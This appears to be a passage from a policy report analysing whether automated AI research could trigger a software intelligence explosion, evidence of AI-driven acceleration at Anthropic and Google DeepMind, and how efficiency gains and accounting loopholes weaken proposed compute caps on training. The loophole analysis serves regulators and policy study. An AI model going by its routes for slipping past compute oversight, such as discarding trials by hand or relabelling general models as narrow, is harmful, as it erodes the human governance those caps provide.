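Progress speeds up by itself only if r is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this model to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford. They used estimates of how past research effort had improved software efficiency in fields such as computer vision, and concluded that r could well be above 1. In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.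 They guessed that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Because the range includes values above and below 1, the model is mainly useful for showing that the outcome depends on r.

These analyses assume AI that can do every part of the research, which would take a very general system. The feedback is much weaker for a narrow optimizer. A faster kernel makes an autotuner slightly cheaper to run, but no better at finding kernels. AlphaEvolve's results do help improve AlphaEvolve itself, but only through Gemini, a general model.

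### Experiments and scarce compute

Research also needs chips, which the simple model leaves out. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a training method can occupy a lot of chips. If AI multiplied the researchers' work by ten and the number of chips stayed the same, many of the new ideas would have to wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. The table shows the pace of research when labor increases and compute does not, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

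| How labor and compute combine | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Amdahl's law | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Cobb–Douglas (the product of the two inputs' square roots) | 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| Easy substitution | 2.6 | 4.6 | No limit |

Amdahl's law is thus a special case of a more general relationship. In it, thinking and computing happen one after the other, so speeding up one doesn't reduce the time the other takes.

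Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software-Only Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave about 2.6, which would mean researchers could largely make up for missing compute. Their other model, in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the leading models, gave about zero, which would mean they could not. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the two models.

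Davidson argues that compute is less of a bottleneck than it looks. AI researchers could choose their experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of capability, so the same chips can run more experiments.

That last point affects the threshold for r. Suppose labor has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, total compute is fixed, and each experiment keeps needing the same amount of it. Progress then speeds up only if r is greater than 1/0.55, or about 1.8, well above Davidson and Houlden's central value. If the compute needed per experiment falls in step with improvements in algorithms, the threshold goes back to 1. But if researchers always need experiments close to the size of the latest models, much of that reduction disappears because those models keep growing. So the disagreement is about whether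 small experiments give reliable answers about large models.

Past progress suggests that experiments on small models sometimes miss the innovations that matter most. Better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance by an estimated factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that removing important innovations from small models one at a time explained a factor of less than 10. Other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. With this switch included, the paper accounts for a factor of 6,930.

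An optimizer that had tested transformers only on tiny models would have measured only a small part of their benefit. This is a serious problem for any search that scores candidates on five-minute runs, and another reason to doubt the strong version of the argument. It also complicates the estimates of r, because some of the apparent return on research came from building larger models.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

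The best direct evidence comes from a small METR team that reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from August to October 2026. The team's main measure was an internal index that combines a model's scores on many tests. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 it has risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

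*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the index may overstate progress on work that is hard to score. METR's overall estimate is a speedup of about 2, with anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change in the rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

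METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but METR calls this a guess. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

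If AI did double the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through the model to estimate how much. If compute and algorithms each provided half of the earlier growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Since faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten.

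Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup, which looks like a good match, but people are poor judges of their own speedups. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree.

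Amdahl's law shows why the assumption matters. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, and each line still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold increase means researchers now spend much less time planning and checking each line. Agents may be doing that work too, or much of the additional code may be worth less. One commenter on Kwa's post describes the second possibility, in which faster coding lets a team test more product ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

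### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, interprets METR's figures to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even the fastest-progress version of the group's model put the probability of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

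They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had reported hardly any change in their forecasts. The November estimate starts from the same numbers as METR's, so it shows how much follows if those numbers are right, but it does not independently confirm METR's estimate.

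In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the 80% figure, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments too, and that both changes speed up research. With the exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute, doubling both would double the pace of software progress. Doubling labor alone would multiply the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is 46% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below 50%.

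This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since experiments use a separate part of the budget. One could argue that AI still deserves the credit if its help was the reason for buying the chips. But the distinction matters for policy because, if experiments need the additional chips, limiting chips would slow research even when the AI researchers are very good.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

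Google DeepMind's October safety report for its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were being automated with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

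On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which includes a great deal of ordinary assistance. It also links his statement to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

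The two accounts are still hard to fully reconcile. The report may cover a period before the effect was large enough to measure, or AI may be saving time on many tasks while something else, such as compute for experiments, limits overall progress. The report uses a stated measure, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. It also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code, and use AlphaEvolve throughout its infrastructure, without clearly changing its overall rate of progress.

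Anthropic may really be different, perhaps because it relies more heavily on agents or has better ones. The companies also use different indexes, and the two findings may be closer than they seem. METR's lower bound of 1.3 would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration on a noisy index with few models.

### Narrow optimizers and general agents

The headline estimates don't split the speedup between narrow optimizers and general agents, but we can roughly estimate the sizes. The first three gains in the earlier table multiply to 1.32. Suppose developers found gains that large every year, on top of what they would have found anyway. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, as Epoch AI has estimated, effective compute grows about fifteenfold. The extra factor of 1.32 would make progress about 10% faster, compared with the 70% that Lifland and colleagues attribute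 to AI.

Even 10% is probably too high for a frontier developer. Nearly all of it comes from Apple's tuning of small models, and the gain was already shrinking as the models grew. But the calculation leaves out unpublished improvements, better chips, and the engineers' time that these searches save. If compute for experiments is the main bottleneck, faster kernels are also more useful than the size of their speedups suggests. Even then, with Tadepalli's exponent, 1% more research compute adds only about 0.45% to software progress.

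The timing also suggests that general agents are the explanation. Google was routinely using Vizier and other tuning programs years before October 2025, so the old rate of progress already included their help. A recent acceleration must come from something that changed recently, and that was mostly the coding agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on them rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison describes. Spending measures use rather than results, but no comparable jump is known for hyperparameter searches.

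General models are also taking over some of the optimizers' work. According to Brown's talk, adapting Anthropic's software to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. When the company first tried AMD's GPUs, its Mythos model got Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help, and wrote or adapted nearly all of the kernels.

The boundary between general agents and conventional searches isn't sharp, since an agent can run a conventional search and use the result. AlphaEvolve combines the two. Of the three gains multiplied above, only Apple's came from a search without a language model. If a ban removed general agents and left conventional searches, developers would keep their autotuners and tuned learning rates, but would probably lose most of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

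## What efficiency gains do to a cap on training compute

A cap on training compute limits how many arithmetic operations can be used to train a model, but not what each operation costs or how much the model learns from it. Automatic optimizers can improve both.

### Cheaper operations and better training

The example run at Aguirre's cap uses 320,000 chips for 90 days. At 2025 prices for Nvidia's H100, those chips cost about $10 billion. Epoch AI reports that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If this continues, chips with the same total speed will cost $3 billion in three years and $1.4 billion in five. More companies and governments could then afford to reach the cap or secretly exceed it.

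Faster kernels also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Raising utilization from 40% to 60% cuts the number from 320,000 to 213,000. Even at 100%, which no real run achieves, the developer would still need 128,000.

The rule for clusters in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) partly compensates for faster chips because it sets the limit in FLOP/s. Aguirre equates the limit of 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s running a model, or only 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth about $5 million. As chips improve, the rule will apply to smaller clusters, which are harder to find, and perhaps eventually to single GPUs. But it does not compensate for better kernels, which get more work out of a cluster just below the limit.

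| What improves | Effect on a run at the cap | Capability within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fewer or cheaper chips | Unchanged |
| Kernels | Fewer chips or less time | Usually unchanged |
| Training methods | Same chips and time | Higher |

Some kernels do raise the capability a developer can reach within the cap, depending on how the regulator counts operations. The KernelBench program for diagonal matrices, for example, performs fewer operations because it skips the zeros. A meter on the chip would record the lower count, which would leave the developer more operations for training. The formula 6 × N × D would give the same total whether or not a kernel skips anything.

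Number formats cause a similar problem, since chips can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would count either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit multiplication would therefore count as a full operation, although it takes the chip about half as much work as a 16-bit one.

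### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Suppose better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of k each year. After t years, a cap of C permits a model as capable as one that would originally have needed

C × k^t.

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which k, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, was 2.5. At that rate, a cap of 10^27 FLOP permits the equivalent of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after one year and 9.8 × 10^28 after five. To keep the permitted capability constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by 2.5 every year, lowering it to about 10^25 FLOP after five years. Aguirre acknowledges that if the most capable systems improve this quickly, a limit on computation would not stay useful for very long.

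Language models may be improving faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 for k, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table covers these rates and the threefold rate that MIRI uses. Its last three columns give the years until a developer could match a present-day run of 10^27 FLOP with much less computation. The consumer GPU is assumed to sustain 10^14 FLOP/s.

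| k | Equivalent of the cap after 3 years | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough (90 days) | Years until one consumer GPU is enough (1 year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10^27 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 10 | 10^30 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

Aguirre would require registration at 10^25 FLOP, and the cluster rule begins at roughly 1,000 H100s. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the consumer GPU as an example of the point at which governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

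### Why the estimates disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 for k, and Barnett gives 3 to 60. The ranges differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The usual figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pretraining between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It finds the least computation any model had used to reach each level of capability, then measures how fast that minimum fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

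A reader of the LessWrong version called the method unreliable because its results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The reader also thought it overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. But the reader agreed that 3 was too low and forecast that the computation needed for one level of capability would fall about 13-fold over the next year.

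These are estimates of catch-up, meaning how little compute it takes to reproduce a capability that already exists. Catch-up can be fast because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, but Aguirre's includes it, so DistilBERT would count as using 103% of the larger model's compute and the saving would disappear. The catch-up estimates therefore overstate how quickly efficiency gains would weaken Aguirre's cap.

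A fixed cap might also slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from using more computation, because innovations such as the transformer help more in larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability is algorithm quality (A) times training compute (T), but raising A above T adds nothing. With T fixed at 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 as A rises from 10 to 100, then stops rising. In that case, C × k^t would greatly overstate how much the cap erodes.

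Another explanation in the same appendix is that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to have them. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Some direct evidence also suggests that progress would continue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the capability available for a fixed training budget rose over time. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 post without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

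The formula also treats k as constant, although AI that does research could raise it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed compute for running AI. Progress became self-accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affected the results more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the 49% figure is not an estimate of how likely acceleration would be under a cap.

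Only part of k comes from narrow optimizers; it also comes from better data and from ideas that people or general models came up with. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts algorithmic progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Suppose narrow optimizers contribute a factor of 1.3 every year, as much as Apple's tuning gained once on a small model. On their own, they would take almost 18 years to produce a hundredfold gain. If k is 10 with them, removing them would lower it to 7.7 and delay the hundredfold gain by three months. If k is 3, the delay would be 16 months. A ban on narrow optimizers would therefore protect the cap most if other progress were slow.

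### What Aguirre's accounting counts

Aguirre defines training compute using a "compute causal graph". The graph for a model's output contains every computation whose result could have changed that output, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another AI model produced some of the inputs, its training counts too, and so on backwards until a person has made a significant change to the input. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

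The appendix doesn't discuss optimizers, so applying the definition to them takes some interpretation. This is one plausible reading:

| Computation | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a chip layout | No | A different layout would give the same numbers |
| Search for a kernel's tile size | Probably not | A different size mainly affects speed |
| Meta-training of a learned optimizer | Yes | A different optimizer would produce different weights |
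| Hyperparameter trials, when a program picks the winner | Yes | A different score in one trial could change the winner |
| The same trials, when an engineer discards the losers | No | Aguirre exempts trials discarded on human judgment |
| Training of a language model that writes the training code | Yes, unless a person significantly changes the code | The code is an output of that model |

The tile-size case is uncertain because of rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Some changes of tile size alter the order of addition, and over a long training run the small differences could change the model's outputs. The definition, read literally, would then include the kernel search. A regulator could reasonably exclude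 differences that have no systematic effect on capability, but Aguirre's text has no such exception.

The exemption for human judgment is easier to exploit. A company could run thousands of trials automatically, then have an engineer look at the ranking and discard all but the winner. The search would be practically the same, but the losing trials would no longer count. MIRI's definition of a training run is harder to exploit this way, because it explicitly includes large hyperparameter searches that update a model's weights.

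It is also unclear how much a person must change to cut the chain. Google's researchers removed redundant lines from the program that became Lion and could argue that this change was significant. A comparable edit to VeLO would be difficult because its rule consists of a trained network's weights.

These distinctions make little difference to the total for narrow optimizers. Even VeLO's meta-training would use only about 0.3% of the cap. If such a search made training 1.3 times as efficient, the developer would gain far more than the search added to the count. The graph leaves out this gain because it measures only the computation spent on an optimizer.

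The cap could be much stricter for general models that write training code. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP writes the code for a successor of the same size, and no person significantly changes that code. The successor's total would include the first model's compute and reach 10^27 FLOP, exactly at the cap, and a third model made in the same way would exceed it. Developers would have a strong incentive to involve a person at each step. At Google, people already steer or contribute to most code changes, but Aguirre doesn't say whether steering an agent is enough to keep the earlier model's compute out of the total.

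### Lower caps and their cost

Aguirre's plan would let an international agency lower the caps. He accepts that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant, in which case regulators would need rules based on risk or capability, and the plan is meant to buy time until then. He intends the caps mainly to prevent runaway superintelligence, and says a compute limit is unlikely to stop AGI unless it is quite low. RT-3 would still cover AGI trained below the cap, but a regulator would have to test for autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is harder than counting operations.

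MIRI's draft starts with a much lower cap. It prohibits using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who can examine the code and data. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict it before training. They set the cap below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3 to leave a margin for better algorithms.

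MIRI's threshold starts a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. By the erosion formula, efficiency gains would cancel that difference in 7.5 years if k is 2.5, but in only three if k is 10. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. After 30 days the change would need the approval of an executive council, on which the United States and China would each have a veto. MIRI would also restrict research on better algorithms, since otherwise the thresholds would have to keep falling.

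Lower thresholds require monitoring smaller clusters. MIRI would allow up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would need five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. If k is 3, after three years of progress it could match that run in 68 days. Scher and colleagues note that the permitted cluster would therefore have to shrink by two-thirds each year, to about five H100s after one year and less than one after three. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

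At first, few people outside AI companies and research groups would notice. The threshold of 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on about 240 billion tokens, which hobbyists would not do by accident. But if that threshold also fell threefold a year, it would be about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP after four years, and Apple's tuning experiment with 1.3 billion weights would need the inspectors' approval. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that limits low enough to stop harmful uses of small models would also disrupt ordinary work such as spam detection, call transcription and protein research.

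Such a threshold could affect the narrow tools that Aguirre wants to encourage. He says AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP if GPT-4 took the commonly estimated 2 × 10^25. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other activities that the technical body considers safe. As the thresholds fall, officials would have to decide more often which systems to exempt.

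## Whether these optimizers count as narrow

An official deciding whether to exempt a chip-layout program or a kernel-writing agent needs a test for narrowness. Aguirre's essay contains three, which sometimes conflict. The first is the safe harbor's requirement that a system have a fixed and quite limited scope of "tasks and operations" for which its makers specifically designed and trained it. In the main text, Aguirre adds that narrow AI needs retraining for new tasks. He also compares narrow AI to ordinary software, which can produce surprising results but stays within its intended scope. A chess program may make moves nobody could have predicted, but it only plays chess, whereas a general system can also surprise its makers with the kinds of things it does.

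### Scores for five systems

The table applies the appendix's tests for strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. The autonomy column counts any long task a system can complete without help.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Strong: places hundreds of macros unaided | Weak: only arranges circuit components | Disputed: Google uses its layouts, but experts mostly beat it on larger public designs | RT-1 or RT-2 |
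| Hyperparameter tuner, such as Vizier | Strong: can work through hundreds of trials overnight | Weak: only proposes values for settings | Strong: such tuners have beaten an expert's settings | RT-2 |
| VeLO | Unclear: makes every weight update in a run but decides nothing else | Weak: only updates weights | Strong: beats expert-designed rules on small networks, where it does best | RT-1 or RT-2 |
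| AlphaEvolve | Strong: can search for days unaided | Strong: takes almost any problem that a program can score | Strong: beat the experts' tile-size rule for a Gemini kernel | RT-3 |
| General coding agent assigned to kernels | Strong: writes, runs and revises code | Strong: the same model can do unrelated work | Strong: Anthropic's Mythos wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels for a new chip | RT-3 |

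AlphaChip, the tuner and VeLO could plausibly claim the safe harbor for narrow systems, but AlphaEvolve probably could not. On these scores, the proposed ban would directly restrict AlphaEvolve, which Google already sells to every cloud customer. With AlphaEvolve in RT-3, Google would need a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level.

The coding agent is in RT-3 even if its owner uses it only for kernels, because the generality test concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it is currently used. Aguirre similarly argues that language models are general, although some people call them narrow because training only teaches them to predict words. Predicting text well takes many different abilities.

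### MuZero, AlphaFold and the tuner

Aguirre rates MuZero as strongly general, but not AlphaFold. MuZero's algorithm can learn many games, but it trains a separate network for each one, and a network that has learned chess can't play Go. By the main text's criterion, this would make MuZero narrow. In the appendix, Aguirre seems to rate the learning method instead of the trained network.

If regulators did the same for optimizers, some of them would look quite general. Vizier has tuned over 70 million objectives at Google, a far wider range of problems than a few dozen games. VeLO can train image classifiers and language models, though not equally well.

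The phrase "tasks and operations" also makes the tuner hard to classify. Vizier performs a single operation, proposing values for a list of settings, but the settings can belong to a speech generator or a chip-design program. If a narrow system must be limited in both its tasks and its operations, Vizier doesn't count as narrow. Google could get around this by offering a separate tuner for each purpose, all running the same code, so the strict reading would achieve very little.

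Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve general-purpose in comparison with AlphaTensor, which worked only on matrix multiplication. They don't mean that it can hold a conversation or draft a contract, and Google could argue that it has just one task, improving programs. Its results are better evidence of how general it is than the label, since they include a scheduling rule, kernels, a circuit and arrangements of spheres. A user can switch it to another problem by supplying a different program and evaluator, with no retraining. Its behavior is also less predictable than that of ordinary software, because every candidate is a new program that may do something nobody intended.

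### From AlphaTensor to general agents

If AlphaEvolve and the coding agents are general, the argument against the ban is much weaker, because the ban would restrict the most productive optimizers. The clearly narrow ones would stay legal, but their gains have been modest, so allowing them would do little harm.

DeepMind's work on matrix multiplication shows how the field has moved from specialized systems toward general models. AlphaTensor, from 2022, used reinforcement learning to find multiplication methods and did nothing else. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, used Gemini, a general model, to write code for the same problem. Novikov and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best known method for every combination of matrix dimensions up to five. Four researchers worked on both systems, so the AlphaEvolve team knew the specialized approach well.

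FunSearch came between the two. Its language models were trained solely on code, which makes them narrower than Gemini.

General agents have since taken over more of the search. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed program controls which earlier candidates the model is given and when new ones are tested. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun read the results, chose the next experiment and could run a conventional search when they needed one. AlphaChip's creators made a similar change when they built a general model for chip design.

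This history doesn't prove that generality caused the improvement. The language models, the evaluators and the hardware all got better between 2022 and 2025, and the experiment that swapped in a small model covered only matrix multiplication. The published gains don't clearly support the objection either. Apple's tuning method, which contains no language model, sped up the training of a small model by a factor of 1.3, while AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but the two results come from very different scales. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is stronger evidence for the objection, because it began years after conventional tuners came into routine use.

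### Narrow uses of a general model

One way to save the argument is to license a system by its function. Aguirre allows for this with a category called Tool AI, which combines general-purpose models of about human ability, narrow AI and guaranteed control, and includes advanced coding assistants. A company could put a general model inside a program that accepts only kernels and returns only edited kernels, then ask a regulator to treat the whole system as narrow.

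The proposal's wording makes it too easy to present a restricted general model as narrow. The autonomy test covers what someone could easily make a system do, and the safe harbor for passive systems requires them to stay passive under modest modification. The generality test and the safe harbor for narrow systems have no such clause, so a developer could argue that the kernel program is narrow even if deleting a few lines would expose the general model. A regulator might answer that the program's scope is then not really "fixed". The restriction is more effective on a company's own servers than in software that people download, because anyone running OpenEvolve with a downloaded model can use that model for something else.

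A license for the kernel program would not cover training the model inside it. If that model is in RT-3, its developer still needs approval before training, whatever the eventual use. Licensing by function therefore works for models that already exist or that regulators have approved, but it does not permit training a stronger one.

General models can also produce narrow ones. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP writes a large collection of kernels, and a developer uses them and another 10^22 FLOP to train a small model that can write only kernels. Aguirre's accounting adds the two training runs together, so the small model's total is slightly more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about half the cap, but too much for the safe harbor based on computation. The small model still qualifies as narrow, because a system needs to meet only one of the grounds for safe harbor.

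The product can be even simpler. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a one-line formula that would keep saving computing resources even if a law shut AlphaEvolve down. A ban on general systems would stop them from making further discoveries, but the discoveries they had already made would stay in use. The small kernel model might become less useful as chips changed, because the general model could no longer write new examples for it.

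Small gains compound. About 26 independent improvements of 1% multiply to the factor of 1.3 that Apple obtained, and about 160 would equal one year's growth in training compute, which is fivefold. Each attempt takes little effort with automatic search, and a company the size of Google has many kernels and settings to work on. But each gain requires a new target, and the gains get smaller as more of the code approaches the limits of the hardware. Dozens of small gains a year could be worth a lot of money without accelerating progress.

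### Who chooses, scores and approves

Autonomy is as hard to classify as generality. The test mentions many-step tasks and complex actions, but it is unclear whether both have to be "real-world relevant" or only the actions. If only the actions do, any long unattended search is enough for strong autonomy. If the tasks do too, AlphaChip might have weak autonomy, because it only produces a list of component positions. Aguirre's examples of strong autonomy are cars, robots and trading bots, which all affect the world directly. On this second reading, AlphaChip, the tuner and VeLO would be in RT-1 at most, and their developers would not have to register them before training.

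People also make important decisions before and after the search. Novikov and colleagues say that a person defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". Their acknowledgements give some idea of how much work people do. They thank 18 people for help with the scheduling project, including five who co-led it, and four more for checking the change to the TPU circuit. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them.

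A human choosing the goal doesn't count for much under the test, since a self-driving car has strong autonomy even though its passenger chooses the destination. Whether people approve a decision before it takes effect matters more. The car turns a corner before anybody can review the decision, whereas Google tested the scheduling rule on recent data before using it across its data centers.

But the test covers what someone could easily make a system do, and a company could easily remove the approval step. The company could apply the best tile-size rule automatically, which would be fairly safe because the rule affects only speed. Removing approval for chip layouts would be just as easy, but an error could ruin a batch of chips, so companies have good reason to keep a person involved. That reason is commercial and doesn't reduce the system's autonomy under the test.

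Writing the evaluator is harder to automate. When the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had an assistant set up their experiments, the assistant's first setup was often wrong. So AlphaEvolve has strong autonomy within a search but much less over a whole research program. The test doesn't distinguish between the two, although automating the whole program would speed up AI development far more.

### Drexler's bounded services

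The strong version of the argument requires that the choosing, scoring and combining also go on without a general system. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case that this is possible. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. No task requires competence at everything.
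2. A specialized service can perform each task, delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time.
3. The results include better algorithms and tools, which developers use to build better services. The technology therefore improves recursively, although no single system rewrites itself.
4. Developing a new service is also a task. Once services can do that too, the collection can supply a system for any job that people request.

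This process could produce general agents, but it doesn't need them as components. People would gradually stop doing the technical work and mostly describe tasks and judge results. A service could know a great deal and still be bounded. Drexler's example is machine translation, which benefits from wide knowledge of the world but produces only translations. The same reasoning would support licensing a kernel program that contains a general model.

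Drexler presented the model largely as good news for safety, because developers have little reason to build a dangerous agent if bounded services can do everything useful. The model is a problem for the proposed ban, because individually legal services could improve AI without limit. Drexler also accepts that people could use these services to build general agents.

Two AI safety researchers disputed the model within weeks. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system can do everything, but argues that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. Writing the reply, for example, required Ngo to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and it is hard to see how separate services would share that work. A single system that picks up new tasks quickly is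 also more efficient than many services that each need the same abilities. A service that coordinates all the others would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, which would make it much like the general agent that the model was supposed to avoid. Ngo also expects companies to remove people who slow the process down or add nothing to it, such as a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice.

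In a summary of Drexler's report on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah (2019) expected services to come first because they need less computation. But he expected a unified agent to win, just as single networks trained on a whole task had beaten systems that people assembled from parts in computer vision and language processing.

In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't build a general agent out of the services, or use them to design one, as soon as that became possible. Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that the agent could do nothing the services couldn't already do. This doesn't help the ban much, since a developer might want such an agent anyway, for instance because it is simpler to manage than a thousand separate programs. Dai also worried that access to the basic services would be hard to limit, and that the services that make the whole collection safer might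 arrive only later.

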